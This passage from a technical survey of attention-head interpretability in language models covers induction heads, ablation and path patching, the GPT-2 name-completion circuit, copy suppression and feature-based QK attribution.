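The token-to-token map of a real induction head is only approximately diagonal. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) computed this map for a head in a masked diffusion language model, which fills in blanked-out tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. The map looked diagonal on a random sample of 26 tokens, but over the full vocabulary, only about one token in five became the top prediction when the head attended to it.

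The dependence on previous-token heads also shows up when researchers remove them from models with MLPs. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) removed both previous-token heads from a 127-million-parameter model, and the score of one induction head fell from 0.70 to 0.01. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine such heads from each of three models with at least a billion parameters, and the models' accuracy on a synthetic induction test fell from between 1% and 5% to 0.3% or less. The low starting accuracy weakens this evidence, and in one of the three models, removing random heads caused most of the same drop.

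### The link to in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts tokens better as it sees more of the text. They measured this improvement as the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token.

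MLPs complicate the analysis of matrix products, so "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" redefines an induction head by its behavior, without reference to weights. An induction head is any head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying).

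In their models with more than one layer, the benefit of context jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A benefit of 0.4 nats means that the extra context multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.5, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

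The evidence so far is correlational. Models that shared a dataset also went through it in the same order, and the largest models had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots. Olsson and colleagues also noted that the models may have learned to compose layers in general at this point, which would have produced induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

Two of their experiments were causal. In the first, they changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from one position earlier:

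k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1),

where α is a learned number for each head and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. This gives a head the shifted key without any help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and two-layer models developed it sooner. In the second experiment, they removed heads from small trained models. In those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning turned out to come from induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, and described their evidence that induction heads do most of the work there as correlational.

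*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out another limit of removing a head from a finished model. Removal can show that an ability now depends on the head, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Testing that requires intervening during training.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only models to label handwritten characters. Each model saw two characters with their labels, then had to label a third that matched one of them. The researchers held chosen activations at ideal values throughout training, so that the model had to learn only the remaining steps. When only copying remained, the loss fell smoothly. When several steps remained, the loss stalled and then dropped. They concluded that the sudden drop comes from the model learning three steps together: the previous-token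 step, the match and the copy.

A simplified version of their toy model shows why this produces a delay. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then increases a in proportion to (1 − abc)bc. This quantity is about 0.01 when all three strengths are 0.1, but 0.9, or 90 times as large, when a is 0.1 and b and c are already 1. Each part therefore grows slowly until the other two are in place.

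Singh and colleagues also found that induction heads were redundant. Accuracy stayed at about 98% when they removed the strongest induction head, and also when they kept that head and removed all the others in its layer. Several previous-token heads fed several induction heads, with no one-to-one pairing. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* found a simpler structure in its small model, where 19 numbers summarise what the model learns. Three of them make up an induction head, and training only those three gave almost the same loss curve. But these toy tasks can only be solved by matching and copying, so the results can't show how much a large language model relies on induction heads.

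Two later studies weakened the broader claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters on few-shot tasks, where the prompt gives solved examples and then a new case. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose average output on a task can help a model do that task even when the examples in the prompt have shuffled answers. The two groups partly overlap, so when they removed one group they kept the top heads of the other. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning differently, and on their measure induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million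 parameters, though the gap narrowed with size.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, so induction might still be a necessary stage in training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a billion-parameter model without rewarding it for induction. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the text, the researchers left the second token of the repeat out of the loss, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. The sudden transition disappeared, and only one of the model's 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80%, against 12 in a normally trained model. After 5,000 steps, the model repeated random tokens with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% after normal training and 93.5% when the same number of tokens was left out at random.

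Yet the model could learn from examples when the answer wasn't there to copy, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing Greece with Athens and China with Beijing. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. When the correct answer was always kept out of the examples, it averaged 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. The experiment shows that this kind of learning doesn't need the abrupt formation of many strong induction heads. It doesn't rule out a role for induction heads, because the accuracies are low and some prefix matching survived.

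*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), however, found that changes to the training data that strengthened or weakened induction heads had the same effect on in-context learning. Repetitive LaTeX and XML files sped up the heads' formation the most. The paper treats the parallel changes in induction heads and in-context learning as causal support for Olsson and colleagues, though repetitive data could also improve in-context learning without acting through induction heads.

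*What Survives the Reset* found a more limited benefit. After 10 million words of further training, models with some preliminary training on English had 45% lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than models that started untrained, but after 300 million words their perplexity was only 1% lower. Transplanting only the induction circuit into an untrained model recovered about 80% of the benefit at 30 million words. So the circuit helps a lot early in training, but a model that starts without it soon catches up by training on ordinary text.

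### "Aunt Sally" in a production model

Kamath and colleagues studied induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". They found that the relevant heads combine two matches, one favouring names of any kind and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. Both are rougher than the match in the exact two-layer circuit, where a feature for "Aunt" at the end of the text would match a feature for "the previous token was Aunt" at "Sally".

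They tested the second match by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the keys of the heads concerned. Because the values were unchanged, the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending to "Sally". When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

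In a second text, the aunt is called Mary Sue, and the model has to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A "Mary" feature on the query side matches "token after Mary" on the key side, as in the original circuit. "Name of aunt or uncle" features on the two sides also match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little. In a two-by-two table of these interactions, the large entries lie on the diagonal, so the table has rank 2 and no single pair of query and key features could reproduce it. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification, since they saw several other matches contributing at once.

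The previous-token step also involves content. The heads that carry "Aunt" forward to "Sally" match first names with titles. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) found something similar in a head it labels a previous-token head. When that head attends from "went" back to "John", components for "name" and "follow a name" contribute strongly, and removing them together with two more general components suppresses the pattern. Position probably matters too, since a text may contain several titles and names, but Kamath and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

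### One name for several mechanisms

Luger and colleagues studied induction heads in the same Claude model over a broad range of text. Heads in early layers mostly copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. Some matched words across languages, "aunt" with "uncle", words with their opposites, or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

One head matched rhymes. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", it attended from the end of "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The main query-side feature was an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature was a line break after an "ee" sound. This is Olah's pairing of X with prev(X), where X is a sound. The OV side copied literally, turning "this token is a line break" into "say a line break", so the approximate matching was all in W_QK. The attributions come from a single pair of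 positions, but they explain how a head can respond to rhyme while copying like any other induction head.

The looseness can extend beyond W_QK. Olsson and colleagues described a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that attends from a word in one language to the word that should come next in an earlier translation. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, but its copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. It often didn't raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and they guessed that later layers complete the translation.

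Even literal induction can come from different matrix products. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second method, in which an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies that token's position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends there. This is Q-composition, so a test for K-composition alone would miss it. The masked diffusion model in *Induction in Both Directions* uses both kinds of composition. The position to fill in is blank, so a neighbouring token has to supply the query.

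A head can also pass the prefix-matching half of the behavioural test but lower the logit of the token that an induction head should promote. Many studies identify induction heads by prefix matching alone, which measures where a head attends but not what it writes. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each of their models. Six of the ten lowered that token's logit in the model trained without a reward for induction, compared with two of the ten in the normal model.

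In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, "induction head" is shorthand for matrix products that anyone can compute and check, and those products correctly predict how the head behaves on random tokens. In larger models, the term covers any head that behaves in roughly the same way, and researchers have to work out the mechanism separately for each one.

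## The view that function shows only in behaviour and intervention

Researchers identified the induction heads of large models by running the models, and Wang and colleagues represent the view that any head should be studied this way. On this view, a head's function is what it does on real text, and researchers test for it by removing the head or altering its output and seeing what changes. The matrices determine how a head would respond to any vector, but the rest of the model determines which vectors reach it and how its output is used. A head that could copy names but never attends to one therefore doesn't have the function of copying names.

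### Attention maps as explanations

Where a head attends is the easiest thing to observe about it. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention patterns of BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in blanked-out words and can attend both left and right. They treated each of its 144 heads as a crude parser. For every word in a set of newspaper sentences, they took the word a head attended to most as its prediction of the grammatically related word. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed rule, which was to pick the word two places to the left. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for a fixed rule.

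These were among the best cases. For compound nouns, the best head barely beat the fixed rule (70.4% against 70.2%), and no single head did well at grammar overall. Clark and colleagues also found that heavy attention doesn't always mean much influence. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to the separator marker that ends each passage. Gradients indicated that changing the amount of attention to the marker hardly changed the model's output, so they suspected that heads attend there when their usual function doesn't apply. In the direct-object head, for example, words that weren't nouns mostly attended to the marker.

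A head can attend strongly to a position that has little effect on its output. Position j contributes A_ij W_OV x_j, which is small whenever W_OV maps x_j close to zero, even if A_ij is large. Attention can also shift between two positions with similar vectors without changing the output much.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) used two tests to examine whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. If they do, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should give a different prediction. The main models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was only about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately. In one negative review the model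 attended to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that focused on "was" and left the prediction unchanged.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights by hand, separately for each text, and left the rest of the model unchanged, so nobody had shown that a trained model would ever produce such weights. They also argued that attention can offer one explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one. They trained whole models that made the same predictions with different attention, though the differences were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.

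They then used the attention weights as fixed guides for a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On hospital records for diabetes, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.753, the alternative weights 0.503, and equal weights 0.404. So the original weights did favour informative words. But on a similar task for anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well as the original ones. On two sets of news articles, the full model didn't need learned attention, since equal weights worked nearly as well. They argue that attention doesn't explain a model's predictions in such cases.

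None of these experiments involved transformer heads, but the dispute affected how people studied those heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes it as a main reason for the move from looking at attention maps to removing heads. Attention maps remain a good source of hypotheses, but they can't show that the model uses what a head attends to.

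### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Ablation tests a head's function by replacing its output, and the result depends on the replacement. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit of the right answer when a name occurs twice in the text and 1 otherwise, and every test sentence repeats a name. Setting the head's output to zero lowers the logit by 5. Replacing the output with its average over the test sentences changes nothing, because it is the same in all of them. Replacing it with its average over sentences with no repeated name lowers the logit by 4.

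No replacement is neutral, so the size of an ablation effect means little unless one knows what replaced the output. But researchers can choose a replacement that suits the claim they are testing. Wang and colleagues averaged outputs over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that one name was repeated. The model needs that information, among other things, to solve the task.

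Activation patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with the same head's output on a single other prompt. The model then recomputes everything after the head as usual. If the prediction changes, the head was carrying information that differs between the two prompts. The change measures the head's total effect, which includes its direct contribution to the logits and what later heads do in response.

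Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates one route. It measures how much a sending head matters through one particular receiver, such as the query of a later head:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the second prompt, and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sending head its output from the second prompt, and freeze all other heads at their original outputs. MLPs recompute, so the change can reach the receiver directly or through MLPs, but not through any other head.
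3. Save the query that the receiving head would compute in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only that query, and let everything after it respond normally.
5. Compare the prediction with the original one, and average over a few hundred pairs of prompts.

The receiver can also be a later head's key or value. If it is the final residual stream, the method gives the sender's direct effect on the logits.

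### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured performance by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences built from 15 templates, so the geometric mean of the probability ratio between the right name and the wrong one was about 35. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

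They worked backwards from the output, patching the direct path from each head to the logits, and found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contributed most to the right answer. At the final word, "to", these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". The more these heads attended to a name, the more they raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

To check that the Name Mover heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at various names after the first MLP and multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attended to names in the same way but lowered the logits of those names.

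Wang and colleagues next investigated why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". The Name Movers' values seemed only to copy, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task, so the team patched the paths into the Name Movers' queries. Patching four heads made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John". At the final word, these four heads attend mostly to the second "John". Wang and colleagues called them S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the clause.

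These heads could be passing on "avoid the name John" or "avoid the position where John first appeared". To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. Some of these sentences had random names in place of the originals, and others had the first two names swapped, so that the position signal pointed to "Mary".

| Name signal | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
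|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The figures are the resulting logit differences. They fit fairly well to 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where a correct signal counts as 1, a reversed one as −1 and a random one as 0. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. When Wang and colleagues put extra text before the sentence, the logit difference barely changed, which suggests that the heads pass on the distance between the two "John"s rather than an absolute position.

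The S-Inhibition heads never attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Patching the paths into the S-Inhibition heads' values revealed two heads that attend from the second "John" to the first, and two induction heads that attend to the word after the first "John". Patching the paths into the induction heads' keys then revealed two previous-token heads.

| Class | Heads | Role in this task | Path that revealed them |
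|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output | To the logits |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of "Mary" | To the logits |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer Name Movers away from "John" | To the Name Movers' queries |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first appeared | To the S-Inhibition heads' values or keys |
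| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by a different route | To the S-Inhibition heads' values or keys |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" | To the induction heads' keys |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names if the Name Movers are missing | To the logits, with the Name Movers removed |

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference stayed at 87% of its normal value. They also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model works by detecting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should lead to more wrong answers. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a similar sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%, so the increase didn't come simply from adding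 a sentence.

The explanation doesn't cover how the S-Inhibition heads find the second "John". It also leaves every MLP in place without explaining what the MLPs do. When every MLP except the first is removed, the model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

### Compensation

Each class has several heads, so Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once to check for other heads with the same function. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because the eight Backup Name Movers now did most of the copying. Path patching had shown that these heads contributed little before the removal. Four of them behave much like ordinary Name Movers. The other four vary, and one of them mainly copies the wrong name.

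This is a problem for the whole approach, because a small ablation effect no longer shows that a head does little. Kadem and Zheng make the general point that a head's importance depends on the other heads. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the compensation to the two negative heads. These heads lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have raised, so they subtract less when the Name Movers are removed. For instance, if a Name Mover adds 3 to a logit and a negative head responds by subtracting 1, removing the Name Mover lowers the logit by only 2.

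To measure this, McDougall and colleagues recorded what each later head contributes to the logit difference before the Name Movers are removed (x_c) and afterwards (y_c). Head c's share of the repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i),

where the sum runs over everything after the Name Movers. The two negative heads together account for 39%. The backup heads work by another mechanism. Wang and colleagues had guessed that compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McDougall and colleagues, however, found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout.

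One way to address the problem is to freeze the other heads, as path patching does. In the example, freezing the negative head would reveal the Name Mover's full contribution of 3. Kamath and colleagues used the same idea when they held other heads' attention patterns fixed in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. But freezing puts the model into a state it would never reach by itself, because the negative head keeps suppressing a name that nothing has promoted. The head contributes 3, but the model would lose only 2 without it. Both figures are useful, and results from studies that report only one can seem to conflict about the same head.

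### Copy suppression, successor and retrieval heads

Researchers have named many other heads, on very different kinds of evidence. One of the best-supported cases is head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues had called a Negative Name Mover. McDougall and colleagues argue that lowering the logits of names is part of a more general function. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", simple copying would predict "love" again, and suppressing "love" makes "war" more likely.

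They first sampled predictions on ordinary web text from the 5% where the head had the greatest effect. About 80% of the sample were cases of copy suppression. They then checked the weights. In the head's OV table, computed with the first MLP included, 84.7% of vocabulary items had their own output among the ten they lowered the most. For the QK side, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the token's own.

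Finally, they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position they kept only the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting at that point, and only the part of each contribution that lowered the token's own logit. They scored the result as

1 − D_kept / D_removed,

where D_kept is the average change in the model's predictions under this restriction, and D_removed is the change when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect entirely. (They measured change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) The score was 76.9%. So most of what this head does has a short description, although McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the suppression occurs or how strong it is. The result also depends on both ways of studying a head: the text showed them what to look for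 in the weights, and the ablation tested whether it was enough.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe heads that map an item in an ordered sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". They found such heads in models of different sizes and architectures. The heads rely on a shared set of features that represent numbers by their remainder after division by 10, so 3, 13 and 23 share a feature. On training data, the heads were important for predicting the next item in a sequence. They also have unrelated functions, so "successor head" describes only part of their behaviour.

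Retrieval heads find an answer in a long text. Wu and colleagues proposed the usual test, in which the model must answer a question about a sentence (the "needle") hidden in a long document. A head scores when the token it attends to most is inside the needle and is also the token the model produces next. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, object that this test can only find heads that copy. If the needle links someone called Yuki to the Eiffel Tower and the question calls for the name, the test would miss a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki".

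Their method, LOCOS, scores what the head writes. For the correct answer token y, the contribution of position j is

φ_j = A_ij u_y^T W_OV x_j,

where u_y is the row of the unembedding matrix for y, written as a column. The score adds up φ_j over the needle and subtracts what a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text contributes on average. A head that always favours some common word, wherever it attends, therefore gets a score near zero.

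Gema and colleagues tested the scores on questions whose answers the model can't find by matching words. They ablated a head by replacing its query with an average query, so the head still produced output but no longer responded to the question. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, normally scored 0.401 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered the score to 0.000, while ablating the top 50 heads by the standard test lowered it to 0.292. Ablating random heads had little effect. With the LOCOS heads ablated, the model could still recall facts from training and do simple arithmetic.

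The method picks heads that raise the correct answer's logit and then shows that removing them hurts the answer, so this result may be circular. To address this, Gema and colleagues also removed heads that raise that logit strongly but mainly from positions outside the needle, and performance stayed near normal.

To measure how much scoring what a head writes helps, another control compared the needle with the rest of the text using attention weights alone. In Qwen3-8B, removing 50 heads chosen this way left a score of 0.148, so this version did worse than LOCOS but much better than the standard test. The two versions were about equal in two other models, and in Gemma-3-27B the attention-only version found the more damaging heads. Much of the gain over the standard test therefore seems to come from comparing the needle with other text, while the OV term seems to make the method more reliable.

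LOCOS counts only what a head writes directly towards the answer. A head that helps by influencing a later head, as the S-Inhibition heads do, could score close to zero. The scores are also more informative about groups of heads than about individual heads. In Qwen3-8B, only two of the ten top-scoring heads were also in the top ten when Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching.

### How far the labels carry over

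*Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the growing number of named heads into four stages borrowed from accounts of human problem solving: recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the text, reasoning about it, and preparing the answer for expression. This makes the literature easier to navigate, but the labels don't all mean the same kind of thing, because some rest only on where a head attends and others on what it writes or what the model fails to do without it. Most labels are also based on only one task each.

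Even within GPT-2 small, the labels from the name task seem too narrow. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, which has no grammar and hardly any names, most of the Name Movers and their backups still raise the logit of the correct next token, and the negative heads still lower it. In the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads with large direct effects on the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names.

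In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for the same classes of heads in three models that use about a billion parameters for each token. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, mean-ablated each group, and compared the name-mover and S-Inhibition groups with random heads from the same layers. The table shows the change in accuracy on the name task in percentage points, with the average for random heads in brackets.

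| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token pattern | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover pattern | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−1) |
| S-Inhibition pattern | −33 (−4) | −32 (−7) | +1 (−11) |

Each model depends most on a different group. In Pythia, the heads that attend to the right name, as Name Movers do, aren't needed, at least when everything else is intact. But removing them together with the S-Inhibition group cut accuracy by 53 points, more than removing either group alone, and the model then scored the wrong name above the right one. Compensation may therefore hide a real role for these heads here too.

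Xu also labels heads by a weaker standard than Wang and colleagues, who required a Name Mover to copy the name as well as attend to it. Some of the apparent differences between models may therefore come from heads that attend to the right name but write something else. Results for GPT-2 small also conflict, and the conflict is unexplained. Xu reports that the model prefers the right name only 57% of the time, while Wang and colleagues report 99.3% on very similar prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

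Collecting head behaviour automatically from ordinary text reduces the need for hand-written prompts. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, did this for StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. They ran the models on real Java files and treated each head's attention pattern as a 256-by-256 image. They trained a vision model to fill in missing patches in 72 million of these images, so that it learned recurring shapes, and they grouped similar patterns. The vision model also worked fairly well on patterns from StarCoder2 models it hadn't seen in training.

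Katzy and colleagues could predict from the patterns alone whether the code model's next output would be correct, with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task. If right and wrong outputs are equally common, 55% is barely better than guessing. Removing a few of the heads the analysis picked out raised the code model's accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made it collapse. The images show where heads attend but not what they write, so Katzy and colleagues propose the method as a low-effort way to choose which heads to examine in detail.

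## The view that attention must be explained through features

An attention map shows which word a head attends to, and ablation can show whether the model depends on the head, but neither identifies the properties of the two words that made the attention score high. Kamath and colleagues look for those properties among features, because the input to a head beyond the first layer contains much more information than the tokens alone.

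Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose attention a token table could not explain. It attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia and had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and written Zambia features into the stream at "a". The largest term in the later head's score came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries the median was 0.27, so a mismatch of countries matters but isn't the whole explanation.

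### Expanding the attention score

Kamath and colleagues call their method QK attribution. It begins with SAEs that describe the residual stream at each layer. At the attending position i, the SAE gives

x_i = x̂_i + e_i, where x̂_i = b + a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + …

As before, the f's are feature directions, the a's their strengths and b a constant vector, here called the bias. The error e_i is whatever part of the stream the SAE fails to reproduce. The attended position j has the same form, with strengths c_1, c_2, … and error e_j. Substituting both into the score, and leaving out the division by √d_head, gives

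x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_m Σ_n a_m c_n (f_m^T W_QK f_n)

+ Σ_n c_n (b^T W_QK f_n) + Σ_m a_m (f_m^T W_QK b) + b^T W_QK b

+ e_i^T W_QK x_j + x̂_i^T W_QK e_j.

The first line pairs every query-side feature with every key-side feature. The second contains the terms with the bias, and the third contains every term that involves an error. Elhage and colleagues used the same kind of expansion to study composition, but split the stream into the outputs of earlier heads, not into features.

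Suppose an "opposite" feature has strength 3 at the query position, an "adjective" feature has strength 2 at the key position, and f_opposite^T W_QK f_adjective is 0.5. The pair then adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score, and setting either strength to zero removes that contribution. If b^T W_QK f_adjective is 0.4, the adjective feature also adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, whatever the query-side features are. Bias terms like this describe what a head attends to by default.

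With 50 active features at each position, plus a bias and an error, the expansion has 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms. Researchers sort the terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones.

The algebra is slightly more complicated in real models, which rescale the residual stream before it reaches a head. The method therefore holds the scaling fixed for the text being analyzed. Rotary position encodings also make the interaction between two features depend on the distance between their positions. The expansion explains only one attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions.

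### Which heads moved the information

A large model has too many heads and pairs of positions to expand them all, so Kamath and colleagues first work out which heads mattered for a prediction. They start from an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are the features active on one text and whose edges measure how much one feature contributes to another. Anthropic's earlier graphs treated the attention patterns as given. For the "Aunt Sally" text, such a graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show which heads carried the name or why they attended to it.

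Take a source feature f_s with strength a_s at position j, and a target feature f_t with strength a_t at position i, one layer later. The part of the edge that passes through attention is

Σ_h a_s a_t (f_t^T W_OV^h f_s) A^h_ij.

Each term in the sum is the head loading of head h. It is large when the head attends strongly from i to j and its OV matrix maps the source feature to a vector that points along the target feature.

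The formula applies only when the two features are in neighbouring layers. If they are further apart, information can travel through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains multiplies with every layer, as in path expansion. Kamath and colleagues keep chains of heads out of individual edges by placing SAE features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers.

Because the MLP between two layers is nonlinear, this method's edges rely on gradients that may hold only for the text being analyzed. Kamath and colleagues also tried adding features to the output of each attention layer, and replacing attention layers with networks built from features. In both cases, errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graph. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University did replace attention, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the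 resulting graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

### Opposites, multiple choice and correctness

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", meaning "big". An earlier attribution graph had an edge from "small" features to "large" features, and the researchers guessed that some heads invert meanings. The head loadings traced the edge to a limited set of heads, and QK attribution identified "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to answer with "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. These interventions test why the heads attend, while the evidence that the same heads turn "small" into "large" comes from the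 loadings.

The second case is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that carry "B" to the output respond to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. Part of their score comes from the query-side bias, so they always tend to attend to correct answers. Features that are active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question add to the score and strengthen this tendency.

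To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. In two further versions, they also strengthened those features on option A or option C. They report that the model's answers confirmed the mechanism. This explains how the model picks the option it has marked as correct, but they couldn't establish how it identifies 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to draw on features for 1945 and on features for the end of the war that are active in the question. The contributions from the question's tokens ran mostly through error terms, which have no labels, so the trace stopped there.

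In the third case, the model is asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?". It answers "Yes", and if "red" replaces "yellow" it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both versions, the features that led to the answer drew on much the same features at "banana", many of them generic features of nouns, but different heads carried them.

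One group of heads, called concordance heads, carried the information when the statement was true, and another group, called discordance heads, carried it when the statement was false. Pairs of "yellow" and "banana" features raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. Pairs of "red" and "banana" features did the opposite, so the comparison between color and object happens in the attention score. The OV matrices then turned what the heads read at "banana" into a "plausible property" feature in the concordance heads and a "discordant statement" feature in the discordance heads.

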